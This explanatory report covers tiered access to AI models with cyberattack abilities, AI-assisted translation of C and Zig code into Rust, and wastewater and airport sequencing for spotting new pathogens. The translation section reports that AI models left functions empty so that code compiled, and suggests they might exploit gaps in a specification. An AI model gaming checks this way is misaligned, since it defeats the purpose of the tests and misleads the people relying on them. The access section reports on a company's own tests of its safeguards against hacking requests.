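The more dangerous a model is, the more strictly its developer should control access. If the model is not much better than what anyone can download, the developer should promote access by releasing it widely and perhaps paying security startups to build products with it. For a riskier model, the developer should manage access by checking who applicants are, limiting what each may do and monitoring them. For the most dangerous models, the developer should deny access by default and admit only a few defenders.

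The choice of which defenders get access to a model depends on whether they can handle it securely and how many other people rely on them. A large software supplier or security company scores well on both, because one repair there protects all its customers. Independent researchers can be disproportionately useful, and might get tools for a defined purpose such as testing open-source code. A rural hospital matters a great deal to its patients but may have nobody who could use such a model safely. It would do better with a finished product, or with a service in which a government or company keeps the model, runs a simulated attack and gives the hospital a list of what to fix.

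Anthropic has moved along this scale since April, when Glasswing began close to denial by default. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a program with three tiers (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). Defense Access covers tasks such as analyzing malicious software, and is open to security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the applicant has permission to test. Specialized Access is for a small group authorized to test systems such as power grids and flight controls, and Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government.

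The access tier makes a large difference to what the safeguards block. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. For a user outside the program, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. This was the company's own test, and it didn't include people trying to trick the safeguards.

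Some defenders can benefit from a model without being able to direct it. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's scanning product runs Mythos 5 on a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. This suits small companies because a list of flaws in their own code offers much less opportunity for misuse than direct access to the model.

### Complaints about who gets in

Vetting can be too loose. Justicz got into Daybreak's general defensive tier by uploading a photo of his driver's license, and a criminal could presumably do the same. But a stricter check might have kept out a hobbyist who went on to find a severe flaw. Justicz also complains that OpenAI recently weakened that tier's model, making it worse at the work he joined to do.

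Individual researchers can't currently apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier, however good their record. The US government takes part in reviewing the top tier, so a power company outside the US that wants to test its own grid at that level would need approval through a process that includes US officials. The company might be refused, or might not want to ask.

Other professionals say that restrictions limit their work while attackers use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. That complaint gets stronger as open-weight models catch up. Almost seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had repaired 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Seven months is about the upper estimate of how far open-weight models trail at hacking, so most of the open-source repairs that defenders' head start was supposed to allow had not happened by the time it was expected to end.

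The companies have offered money as well as access. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidized use of its tools over six months for essential services and organizations with few resources. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security groups and set aside $35 million in credits, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits pay for running a model, and if they are used mainly to find flaws, they will add to the backlog of repairs. Paying a maintainer's salary would reduce that backlog. Anthropic does plan to direct some of its credits toward repairs, though.

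### The precedent of fuzzers

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan offer freely available bug-finding tools as a precedent. These include fuzzers, which feed a program millions of odd inputs until one causes a crash, often a sign of a flaw. Defenders paid for most of the tools' development and made them part of ordinary testing. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why society, having absorbed that change, should need extraordinary measures for the next one.

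Much of this also applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. A developer can run an agent on new code before releasing it, when no attacker has seen the code and flaws are easy to fix. Developers also have the source code, the test suite and the people who wrote the program, while an attacker targeting a commercial product often has none of these. The maintainer's repair works for every user, but an attacker has to break into each victim's system separately.

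A fuzzer only produces a crash. Someone with rare skills must then work out whether the crash is useful and build an attack from it. PHP's maintainers knew of a flaw for two years that nobody could exploit, until AI-assisted researchers built working attacks on it within two weeks. Setting up a fuzzer also takes expertise, which kept out most amateurs. According to OpenAI, engineers at Trail of Bits used one of its models to build a complete fuzzing laboratory in less than a day, which they estimate would normally take at least several weeks. This saves defenders a lot of work, but it also removes a barrier for everyone else, including attackers.

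Years of fuzzing also missed more flaws than people supposed. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws, some of them decades old, in programs that fuzzers had tested for millions of hours. Defenders did adopt the older tools, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, but many flaws were still undiscovered when a better tool arrived. Attackers who get that tool will be looking for the same flaws.

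The precedent of fuzzers, which ended up favoring defenders, is most convincing for browsers, cloud services and other products whose makers can search, repair and update everything themselves. Wide access to AI could well favor the defenders of these products too. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing and OpenAI's grants important but insufficient for poorly defended organizations such as schools and hospitals.

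### Hospitals, utilities and old devices

Hospitals benefited from fuzzers only through updates from their suppliers, and they mostly benefit from AI agents in the same way. This fails when a device's supplier has gone out of business, no longer supports the device, or can't update it without taking it out of service. Operators of critical infrastructure often run heavily customized equipment. They struggle to test repairs on it and can't repair some of it at all.

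The contestants from DARPA's challenge have tried to help such operators directly. Theori, which came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some organizations didn't understand how the system would work on their equipment, some believed their own staff were enough, and others were interested but couldn't get permission. A better AI model won't remove any of these obstacles.

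The software built into devices is also harder for AI models to interpret, because it usually comes as binary (the raw instructions a chip carries out) rather than the source code a programmer writes. Trail of Bits had to build a new system to analyze medical devices. The company says it has used this system, together with the US Department of Health and Human Services, to fix many flaws by working closely with hospitals and their suppliers. It doesn't say how many, but this is the most encouraging case among the slow adopters.

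Testing repairs automatically may matter more to these organizations than finding flaws. DARPA's contestants had to prove that a repair worked and didn't break the program, and their later systems still do this. A utility that could see such a test on a copy of its own equipment would have less reason to put off an update. Where no update is possible, it has to make the flaw harder to reach. It can require a second proof of identity at login, switch off functions it doesn't use, and keep logs to detect intruders. Anthropic recommends all three because they don't depend on a repair arriving in time.

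## Can software be built so that whole classes of attack fail?

Programmers can make some of the most common attacks nearly impossible by using a language that doesn't allow the mistakes behind them. Glasswing and Daybreak help people repair such mistakes one at a time, while changing the language removes the whole category, including flaws nobody has found yet. For small, critical programs, engineers can also prove mathematically that the code does what it should. Both methods used to cost too much for most existing software, but AI is making the first much cheaper.

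### Memory safety

A program keeps its data in memory, which works like a long row of numbered boxes. Suppose a hospital's program stores five appointments in boxes 1 to 5, and box 6 holds part of a password. A visitor asks for the sixth appointment. If the program is written in the older language C, it may read box 6 and send the visitor that part of the password. C doesn't check where a list ends, so the programmer has to add the check.

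The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 worked much like this. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, did not check whether a message was as long as the visitor claimed, and could send back private data stored after it. Writing past the end of a list can be even worse, because an attacker might overwrite the memory that records whether he has logged in.

Memory-safe languages rule out these errors. Rust is the usual replacement for C because it is about as fast. A Rust list stores its length, so asking for the sixth of five items stops the program instead of revealing the password. Rust also prevents "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. The compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, rejects code that could do this. Programmers can bypass some checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need to call C code or control hardware directly.

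Dan Wallach, who manages DARPA's research on memory safety, writes in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (2026) that memory errors account for roughly 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Windows and the Chrome browser.

The best evidence that changing languages helps comes from Google's Android operating system. Google concentrated on new code, and in 2022 Android 13 became the first version with most of its new code in memory-safe languages. Android's yearly count of memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to Google (2022), and to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 percent over six years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share dropped below 20 percent for the first time in 2025. The old code still has flaws,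 but developers gradually fix them, and the new code adds very few.

Google acknowledged in 2022 that this correlation doesn't prove the new languages caused the decline. Google also compared the languages more directly and found that Android's Rust code has about a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line as its C and C++ code. A commenter in an online discussion of *Rust in Android* points out that the Rust figure is based on a single flaw, so it could be far off. But even if the true Rust rate were five times higher, the C and C++ code would still have about 200 times as many flaws per line.

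Google also found that its engineers had to undo Rust changes a quarter as often and spent 25 percent less time reviewing them. A company therefore has a reason to use Rust for new work even if it doesn't care much about security.

Wallach would prioritize parsers, the parts of a program that interpret incoming data such as a PDF file. They are the first code that an attacker's data reaches, and he says handwritten parsers are arguably responsible for 80 percent of the flaws in C and C++ programs. Google (2025) similarly chose Rust for the part of Android that exchanges files with Apple's AirDrop, because that part handles data from other people's devices.

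### Translating old code

The main expense is rewriting existing software. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. Conventional translation tools are cheap, but most of the Rust they produce is marked "unsafe", so the new program keeps many of the old one's risks.

In May 2026, one engineer, Jarred Sumner, used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate his program Bun into Rust in 11 days. Bun runs software written in JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. It consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer much as C does, and it had repeated memory errors. Sumner describes the translation in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral source.

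Sumner first worked out rules for translating each Zig pattern and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy translated each piece of code, and two others checked it for errors. The reviewers saw only the code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught several mistakes that the compiler had accepted, including a use-after-free error where the new code interacted with an older C library.

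The translation used about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks it would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. He merged it after it passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms, and he didn't delete or skip any. Each full run made more than a million checks. The tests were in a different language from Bun, so they worked on both versions without changes.

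Those tests show that the new Bun behaves like the old one in the situations they cover. They missed at least 19 new faults, which the team later fixed, and they weren't designed to check whether an attacker could break in. The team has since run 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool and fuzzed Bun's parsers continuously, but Sumner reports no independent audit. About 4 percent of the Rust code is in unsafe blocks, and Bun still depends on large C and C++ libraries, including the engine that runs JavaScript.

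One of the 19 faults shows what Rust adds. Claude had copied an off-by-one error from the old code and set a limit too low, which let real projects trigger the error. Rust stopped the program before it could write past the end of a list. The program still crashed for users, but an attacker could use the fault only to cause that crash.

By July, the Rust version of Bun was running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Willison (2026) confirmed this by inspecting his own copy. Bun was then offering the Rust version only as a preview.

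### TRACTOR and the Great Refactor

Few old programs have tests as thorough as Bun's, or a creator available to supervise. DARPA's TRACTOR program (Translating All C to Rust) seeks methods that work without those advantages. DARPA wants the translated code to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's work. Six teams started in June 2025, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests their work. One team, from four universities, received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). Another combines AI models with conventional rule-based program analysis, according to Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*. In his 2026 talk, Wallach said it was too early to rank the teams.

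Intel's team has published the most detailed results, in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026). The team tested a tool that translates one function or data structure at a time and rejects any unsafe code. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the tool produced translations that passed every test for 75 of 80 small C projects, which ranged from 150 to 3,000 lines. On *CRUST-Bench*, an older benchmark, OpenAI's o1 model solved only 15 percent of tasks, or 37 percent when it could see its errors and try again. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the programs were different.

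Arvinte and Cornelius then translated about 112,000 lines of code related to Git, a tool that programmers use to track changes, without using its tests. The result compiled with no unsafe code, but several commands crashed immediately because the AI model had left some functions empty, which still compile. Claude had done the same with Bun until Sumner told the copies reviewing its work to reject such workarounds. Repairing the Git code took eight hours of human work and $6.50 of computing. After that, a standard benchmark ran without crashing, and one command gave exactly the same output as the original code on the project they checked.

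Such repairs are possible only if somebody can tell what the program should do. Wallach thinks showing that two programs are equivalent is harder than translating one, because old programs often lack good tests, and the code may be the only record of what its authors intended. AI can also help by writing tests. Intel's team had Claude Mythos Preview write them for 68 C libraries, at a median cost of $4.20. The tests exercised a median of 91 percent of the branches in each library's code, and translations checked against them did as well as those checked against tests written by experts. However, tests derived from existing code can preserve its mistakes, and none of these libraries had more than 3,500 lines.

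Translation can also introduce new problems. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) compared automated translations of some basic command-line tools with a human translation. Newer methods produced less unsafe code but often added risks of crashing, slower performance or errors when several tasks ran at once.

*The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls for a new nonprofit to do this work for widely used software. The nonprofit would translate 100 million lines of important open-source code before 2030, at a cost of about $100 million over five years. It would choose widely used libraries with few maintainers, check the translations, and persuade projects to adopt them. The proposal had not yet secured its funding when IEEE Spectrum covered it, according to a summary on daily.dev.

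| Project | Lines of old code | Cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry estimate for a full rewrite | 1 billion | $1 trillion | $1,000 |
| Great Refactor, planned | 100 million | $100 million | $1 |
| Bun | 535,496 | $165,000 | $0.31 |
| Intel's Git translation | 112,000 | About $2,500 | $0.02 |

The last two rows include only computing costs, so Bun's figure leaves out Sumner's time and Intel's leaves out the repairs. The Great Refactor's budget also has to cover staff, checking and years of work with maintainers, so a dollar a line is ambitious, though no longer absurd.

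IFP expects the project to save about $2 billion. It assumes that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of them at an average cost of $4.8 million each, and that 70 percent of all vulnerabilities involve memory. With those figures, the savings reach $2 billion only if the old code has about one vulnerability per thousand lines. With a tenth as many, the project would save $200 million, still twice its cost. The savings begin only when organizations install the new versions.

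Microsoft has a more ambitious research project. A job advertisement described a goal of eliminating a billion lines of C and C++ by 2030, with each engineer translating a million lines a month. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernize a program of several million lines within months. The Microsoft engineer responsible later said the project was only research and didn't set a strategy for Windows, according to SoftwareSeni. Sumner worked at a rate equivalent to almost 1.5 million lines a month, so the speed has been reached at least once. The criticism still applies to programs whose owners no longer understand them.

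### Proving that a program is correct

Tests only cover the cases somebody thought to try. Formal verification can cover every case the specification describes. It has three parts:

1. Engineers write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof that the code meets the specification.
3. A small, separate program called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones.

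The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what all other programs on a computer can reach). In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that its code, fewer than 10,000 lines of C, matched its specification. DARPA's HACMS project later put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter, and professional hackers who started with control of one part of the onboard computer couldn't reach the flight controls. This is impressive evidence for keeping the parts of a machine separate. But experts needed years to write the proof for seL4, and Bun's old code was more than 50 times as long.

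AI could reduce that labor. Models make mistakes, but the checker rejects a faulty proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. IFP sees Rust as a useful intermediate step because the compiler has already established memory safety. Buyers could also ask for stronger assurance in stages. Slides from HCSS (2026), a conference on reliable software, propose that contractors first supply an accurate description of a system's design, then one of every valid input, and then a certificate of memory safety.

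The checker doesn't verify that the specification itself is right. Suppose an engineer specifies that a sorting program must return a list in order, but forgets to require that the list contain the original items. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that specification. AI models have left functions empty to satisfy a compiler, so they might also exploit a gap like this. People still have to read the specification carefully, which is easier than reading half a million lines of code but requires knowing what the program is for.

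### Attacks that would still work

Neither method protects a hospital if an employee gives her password to a scammer. IFP expects attackers to turn to deception and other weaknesses as memory flaws become rarer. Memory-safe programs can also have other serious flaws. In 2021, attackers exploited one in Log4j, a library written in Java, a memory-safe language.

| Attack or failure | Memory-safe language | Formally verified program |
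|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing past the end of a list | Blocked, except through unsafe or older code | Blocked if the proof covers it |
| Input that makes the program crash | Still possible | Blocked if the specification forbids crashes |
| Database commands hidden in a web form | Still possible | Blocked if the specification forbids them |
| Secrets leaked through a chip's timing | Still possible | Still possible unless the proof models the chip's timing |
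| Faulty hardware | Still possible | Still possible if the proof assumes working hardware |
| Stolen password or deceived employee | Still possible | Still possible |

It is usually better for a program to crash than to leak a password, but crashes still matter to any organization that has to keep its services running. In November 2025, a Rust program that expected a value and didn't find one caused an outage at Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many other companies.

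Some equipment can't run Rust. LWN reported that when Git's developers discussed adopting it, Randall Becker, who maintains Git for the NonStop line of computers, warned that this would "rapidly limit (or eliminate) git's long-term viability". He said that some platforms at risk of losing support hold between 100 million and a billion lines of code. Arvinte and Cornelius write that low-level device software often has to control hardware directly, which safe Rust doesn't allow.

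Newer chips can protect some of the C code that remains. Recent Apple devices attach a small tag to each block of memory and to each reference to it, and they halt a program when the two don't match. The tags have 16 possible values, so a random guess would succeed about one time in 16, but each wrong guess stops the program. Tagging works without rewriting the software but requires a new device, and a hospital that keeps a 15-year-old scanner gets neither rewritten software nor tagged memory.

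## How early could biosurveillance detect an unknown pathogen?

Protection against an engineered pathogen depends partly on noticing the first infections, because doctors can't examine a virus that nobody has made yet. Biosurveillance is the continuous monitoring of people, wastewater or air for signs of infectious disease. Published estimates suggest that a system that reads the genetic material in sewage could detect a new respiratory virus after between one in 10,000 and one in 100 local people have caught it, depending mostly on spending and laboratory methods. Few such systems exist, and a leading American one takes two weeks to turn a sample into a result.

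### Why ordinary surveillance is late

Most outbreaks are discovered because people get sick. A patient sees a doctor, the doctor tests for the likely causes, and eventually somebody notices several patients with an illness that no test explains. This is slow when the illness looks like flu, and much slower when a pathogen spreads for a long time before causing symptoms. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981. Jeff Kaufman, who co-leads detection work at SecureBio, an American biosecurity nonprofit, designs systems with such "stealth" pathogens in mind.

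Suppose infections double every month and each person falls ill a year after catching the disease. By the time the first patient falls ill, infections have doubled 12 times, so about 4,100 people have the disease. If infections instead double every five days and people fall ill five days after catching it, only two people have the disease when the first patient falls ill.

Laboratory tests can also miss an unknown pathogen. The standard method, PCR, is cheap, fast and very sensitive, but it uses short pieces of DNA that attach only to the genome of a chosen pathogen, so it can't detect one that nobody thought to look for.

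### How metagenomic sequencing works

Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, without a target chosen in advance. For wastewater, the process has five steps:

1. Staff at a treatment plant collect sewage, often in small portions over 24 hours. One sample can cover hundreds of thousands of people.
2. Technicians concentrate the viruses and remove some of the material from bacteria and human cells, which would otherwise swamp them.
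3. A sequencing machine reads short fragments of the DNA or RNA that remains. Each result is called a read.
4. Software compares the reads with databases of known organisms and flags anything dangerous or unexplained.
5. Specialists investigate the flagged reads, retest the sample and look for the same sequence elsewhere.

To spot an unknown pathogen in step 4, SecureBio runs software that looks for reads with signs of genetic engineering, such as a join between sequences that don't normally occur together. Another program then gathers overlapping reads to reconstruct the sequence around the join. According to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, this method once found an engineered cytomegalovirus, which turned out to come from harmless vaccine research at one of the monitored sites.

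Software can also look for genetic sequences that are becoming more common. Much of the genetic material in sewage stays at a fairly steady level, so a sequence that doubles every week in several cities probably comes from something spreading, even if it matches nothing in any database. This method needs a lot of data because rainfall and changes in who is in town also alter the readings.

AI could take over more of the investigation. A proposal from IFP gives a hypothetical example in which a system detects an unfamiliar sequence, predicts the shape of the protein it encodes, and finds that the protein resembles one that flu viruses use to infect cells. SecureBio already uses AI to analyze its flags.

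Hybrid capture is a cheaper form of sequencing that uses probes to pull out genetic material from a broad list of pathogens before reading it. Adalja, Cicero and colleagues (2026) describe it as a middle ground in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance*, a report from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It covers many more pathogens than a typical PCR test, but the probes may still miss an unfamiliar one.

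### What an earlier detection is worth

While an outbreak grows exponentially, infections increase tenfold in about 3.3 doublings (log2(10)). If they double every five days, detecting the outbreak at one tenth the number of infections gives about 17 days of extra warning.

| Infections at detection, compared with before | Doublings gained | Days gained if cases double every 3 days | Every 5 days | Every 10 days |
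|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| One tenth | 3.3 | 10 | 17 | 33 |
| One hundredth | 6.6 | 20 | 33 | 66 |

SecureBio currently needs 14 days to turn a sample into a result it can act on, and wants to cut this to three. If infections double every five days, they grow sevenfold in 14 days but only about 1.5-fold in three. Saving those 11 days would therefore help as much as making the system 4.6 times as sensitive. Most of the improvement would come from faster transport, automated sample preparation and better use of computers, which need little new research.

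The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million for this work. SecureBio also assesses AI models for biological risk, so the grant could create a conflict of interest. SecureBio says that a separate team does the assessments and that the money can go only to detection.

### How much sequencing would it take?

A system's sensitivity depends on how many people have caught the virus, how much of it reaches the sample, and how many reads the laboratory pays for. If the software flags a virus after finding a certain number of its reads, the relationship is roughly:

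weekly reads needed = reads needed for a flag ÷ (virus's share of all reads when 1 percent of people catch it in a week × target percentage)

The target is the percentage of people who have ever caught the virus by the time the system flags it. If the system needs 100 sequencing reads of the virus to flag it, and the virus accounts for one read in 10 million, detection at 1 percent takes a billion reads a week and detection at 0.01 percent takes 100 billion.

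The virus's share of reads is the hardest part to know in advance. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated it in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, now SecureBio's detection team. They combined 481 untargeted samples from four earlier studies, three in the United States and one in Copenhagen, with estimates of how many local people had each of 11 viruses. They then calculated the cost of detecting a similar virus at a single site, assuming it would be flagged at 100 reads.

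| Virus and method | Yearly cost to detect at 1 percent | Yearly cost to detect at 0.01 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, untargeted | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Like the COVID virus, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Like the COVID virus, with probes that match it | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

Norovirus, a stomach bug, is cheaper to find because it spreads through feces. The ranges come from differences between the studies. For the same level of COVID infection, the virus's share of sequencing reads was more than 600 times as high in one study as in another. Grimm and colleagues suspect that differences in sewers and laboratory methods explain the gap. A city that wanted this system would therefore have to test its own sewage to learn how much detection its budget could buy.

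In a city of a million people, the two targets correspond to 10,000 and 100 infections. If infections double every five days, meeting the stricter target gives 33 more days of warning. In the study with the best results, this would cost an untargeted system an extra $1.8 million a year. That may be good value for one large city, but at the same price, 1,000 sites would cost about $2 billion a year. The probes are far cheaper, but only for detecting viruses they match.

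These estimates rely on a small amount of data, about three billion RNA reads. None of the untargeted samples contained enough influenza for a reliable estimate, so detecting a flu-like virus could cost more than any figure in the table. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Cost Estimate* (2024) also uses a model in which a faster-growing virus takes more sequencing to catch at the same target, because infected people have had less time to shed it.

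SecureBio and its partners now collect about a billion pairs of reads from each sample, so three samples contain as much RNA data as the whole study. Their network, CASPER, was processing sewage from 20 cities in October 2025. If each site supplied one such sample a week, the study's figures imply that CASPER would detect a COVID-like virus after 0.4 to 1.7 percent of local people had caught it, or not at all if the virus were as scarce in the samples as in the study where it was scarcest. Newer laboratory methods may do better. SecureBio plans to reach 80 billion pairs a week, enough for 80 samples of the current size.

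Kaufman, who builds biosurveillance systems, estimates that detecting a stealth pathogen before it infects one person in 1,000 would cost about $10 million a year. This is a planning figure, and it depends on the same uncertain estimates of shedding.

The results so far are encouraging for known diseases. One of CASPER's partner laboratories found measles in the wastewater of two states before anyone had reported a case, according to Lungfish's *2025 annual report* (2026). Adalja and colleagues report that CASPER also detected a single measles case in Cook County, Illinois. But because measles is already in every database, these results are better evidence that the method can detect small amounts of virus than that it would recognize a new one.

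### Testing travelers

Nasal swabs avoid the dilution that occurs in sewage, but each one covers only one person. *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification* (Kaufman and Rice, 2024) presents a tool for comparing swabs with sewage sampling, because many respiratory viruses are hard to find in sewage. If one traveler in 1,000 is infected, an airport needs about 3,000 random swabs for a 95 percent chance of including at least one infected traveler. If one in 10,000 is infected, it needs about 30,000. Laboratories can pool swabs to save money, but pooling weakens the signal they have to detect.

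The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already runs a Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance program at selected airports. Arriving passengers can volunteer an anonymous swab, and more than a million had taken part by January 2026, according to CDC (2026). The program also samples aircraft wastewater. *CDC's TGS program reaches volunteer milestone* (MLO, 2026) credits the program with early detection of a new subclade of H3N2 influenza in the United States.

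Flu is one of the viruses that the program looks for, however. The Nucleic Acid Observatory points out that its tests detect only known pathogens. The samples could serve a broader system if somebody paid for untargeted sequencing, and IFP has proposed that the government do so for about $80 million a year:

- $44 million for swabs at 20 airports, to detect a respiratory virus before 0.015 percent of air travelers had it.
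- $10 million for aircraft wastewater at six airports, to detect a different range of pathogens before 0.04 percent of travelers had them.
- $26 million for patients' samples that had tested negative for known respiratory diseases.

The detection figures come from simulations by Simon Grimm, who also led the wastewater study, and nobody has tested them at that scale. They are also for detection among travelers, so an outbreak that began in an American town could infect many people there before it showed up in arriving passengers.

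### Coverage and money

From 2020 to 2025, the CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance, mostly from emergency funds. That paid for about 1,500 sampling sites, which at least partly covered 45 percent of the US population. Funding fell to about $155 million in 2026, and the president's budget request for 2027 is $70 million, according to Adalja and colleagues. If coverage fell in proportion to funding, the 2027 request would reduce it to about 9 percent. Most existing programs use PCR to track expected diseases such as flu and measles, so the 45 percent figure overstates protection against an unknown pathogen.

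Adalja and colleagues want the $360 million restored, with part of it used to test metagenomic sequencing on a larger scale. A Houston program can sequence a sample for as little as $500. At that price, sampling a sewer network twice a week would cost $52,000 a year, or $52 million for 1,000 networks. That is well below what Grimm and colleagues estimated for finding a COVID-like virus at 1 percent. Sequencing has become cheaper, but it would be wise to check how sensitive a $500 sample is before funding a program of that size.

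Adalja and colleagues also call for a review of which outbreaks the federal programs have detected over the past five years, and with which methods. The review would help Congress decide whether to pay for more.

The US government has proposed a system, Biothreat Radar, that would identify new pathogens within 24 hours. It would build on the traveler program and CDC's work with laboratories. The UK has a metagenomic program, mSCAPE.

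*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes a permanent national monitoring system that runs all the time, like other infrastructure, so that nobody has to assemble it during an emergency. Its detection chapter treats COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in the existing systems. Laws would set requirements for how much of the country the new system covers, how quickly it detects a threat, and how agencies format their data. Long-term contracts with sequencing companies and laboratories would keep their capacity available.

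To pay for this, Sherwood-Randall recommends a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund with money committed for several years. The fund would match state and local spending and automatically release extra money in an emergency. Longer commitments would help because expiring grants make it hard to keep trained staff. Congress would still need to put money in the fund.

The detection chapter draws on work by Ashish Jha, a former White House COVID-19 response coordinator who co-founded the biological detection company BioRadar. He knows the subject well but has a commercial interest in a larger market for detection. The Belfer plan combines surveillance with some limits on access, including federal rules for advanced AI models and screening of synthetic DNA orders.

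### False alarms, privacy and slow decisions

In 2025 a contractor sequencing American wastewater found fragments of the COVID virus's spike protein alongside what looked like synthetic genetic material, and told public health leaders that it couldn't rule out something malicious. Its report arrived just before a holiday weekend, was full of jargon, and didn't explain how the sample was collected. Experts took several days to establish that the material was a contaminant from the laboratory. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes the case in *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026).

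More sampling will produce more such incidents. If 1,000 sites each send two samples a week and one sample in 10,000 triggers a false alarm, the country gets about ten false alarms a year. A dangerous new pathogen might appear once in 20 years, and officials would deal with about 200 false alarms in that time. If retesting eliminates 99 percent of them, about two remain. But retesting won't eliminate false alarms caused by harmless sequences that really are in the sewage, like the cytomegalovirus from vaccine research.

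The meaning of a signal also depends on where it comes from. In 2024 several American sites found H5 bird flu in wastewater, and health departments investigated whether people were infected. The virus had come from milk processing plants and washing farm vehicles. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that finding anthrax in the wastewater of Uvalde, Texas, would not be unusual, but that a detection of Nipah virus in Nashville would probably be a laboratory error and should be retested. Officials have no standard procedure for distinguishing such cases, or for deciding who can act on them.

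BioWatch, a federal program launched more than two decades ago to detect biological attacks, lost the trust of state and local officials because of its false positives. Those officials also lacked agreed procedures for responding. PulseNet, a network that traces foodborne disease, was more successful. When it adopted genome sequencing, it also introduced common methods and shared data systems, and trained local staff. Johns Hopkins cites an estimate that this prevented 270,000 illnesses and saved $500 million a year. But food poisoning is a known and frequent problem, so officials had many opportunities to practice.

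Some delays are organizational rather than scientific. Adalja and colleagues found that results from airport surveillance don't always reach the nearest city's health department, and that federal agencies often fail to share data with each other. CDC used to spend $360 million, of which just over 3 percent went to managing programs, building dashboards and combining data.

Untargeted sequencing also picks up human DNA, and wastewater can reveal how common HIV or drug use is in a neighborhood. Samples from a large sewer network are hard to trace to individuals but give little information about where an outbreak is. Sampling a single building would locate it better but give residents less privacy. IFP recommends removing human sequences before publishing the data, and Adalja and colleagues want explicit limits on how long agencies can keep it. Such rules matter especially to people who share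 Buterin's worry that governments will keep emergency powers, because residents can't easily opt out of wastewater monitoring.

### Does a warning help if no response is ready?

A few days of extra warning may achieve little. In *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023) modeled what would have happened if hospitals in Wuhan had monitored patients for new pathogens. The hospitals would have detected COVID-19 after about 2,300 cases instead of the actual 3,400, less than three days earlier. Doctors notice a disease like this fairly quickly without such monitoring, because it puts many people in the hospital.

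*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, a RAND analysis (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026), was more favorable to environmental sampling. In its model of a population like a deployed military force, environmental sampling detected a COVID-like virus sooner than wearable sensors or symptom reports did. The advantage shrank for diseases that spread very easily, progress quickly or make nearly everyone ill. Both models simulate particular settings, but they fit the view that continuous sequencing is most valuable against pathogens that don't quickly cause noticeable illness, which may otherwise spread undetected for months or years.

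Early detection has worked well when a treatment or vaccine already existed. In 2013, Israel found poliovirus in the sewage of the town of Rahat and began a mass vaccination campaign before any child was paralyzed. That response would not be possible for an unknown virus, because no vaccine would exist yet.

Suppose a system detects a new virus when 100 people have it, and a vaccine takes 100 days. If infections keep doubling every five days, 20 doublings turn 100 infections into about 105 million before the first dose. If masks and air filters lengthen the doubling time to ten days, the total is about 102,000. They can do this only if people have them when the warning comes, so somebody has to buy the masks and install the filters before an outbreak.

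## Which measures could block an engineered pathogen?

Respirators and clean indoor air are probably the best protection in the first weeks of an engineered outbreak, because they work against airborne viruses that nobody has identified yet. Screening DNA orders helps before an outbreak, by making a pathogen harder to build. Vaccines and drugs take longer to arrive. AI can speed up their design, but trials, manufacturing and delivery take most of the time.

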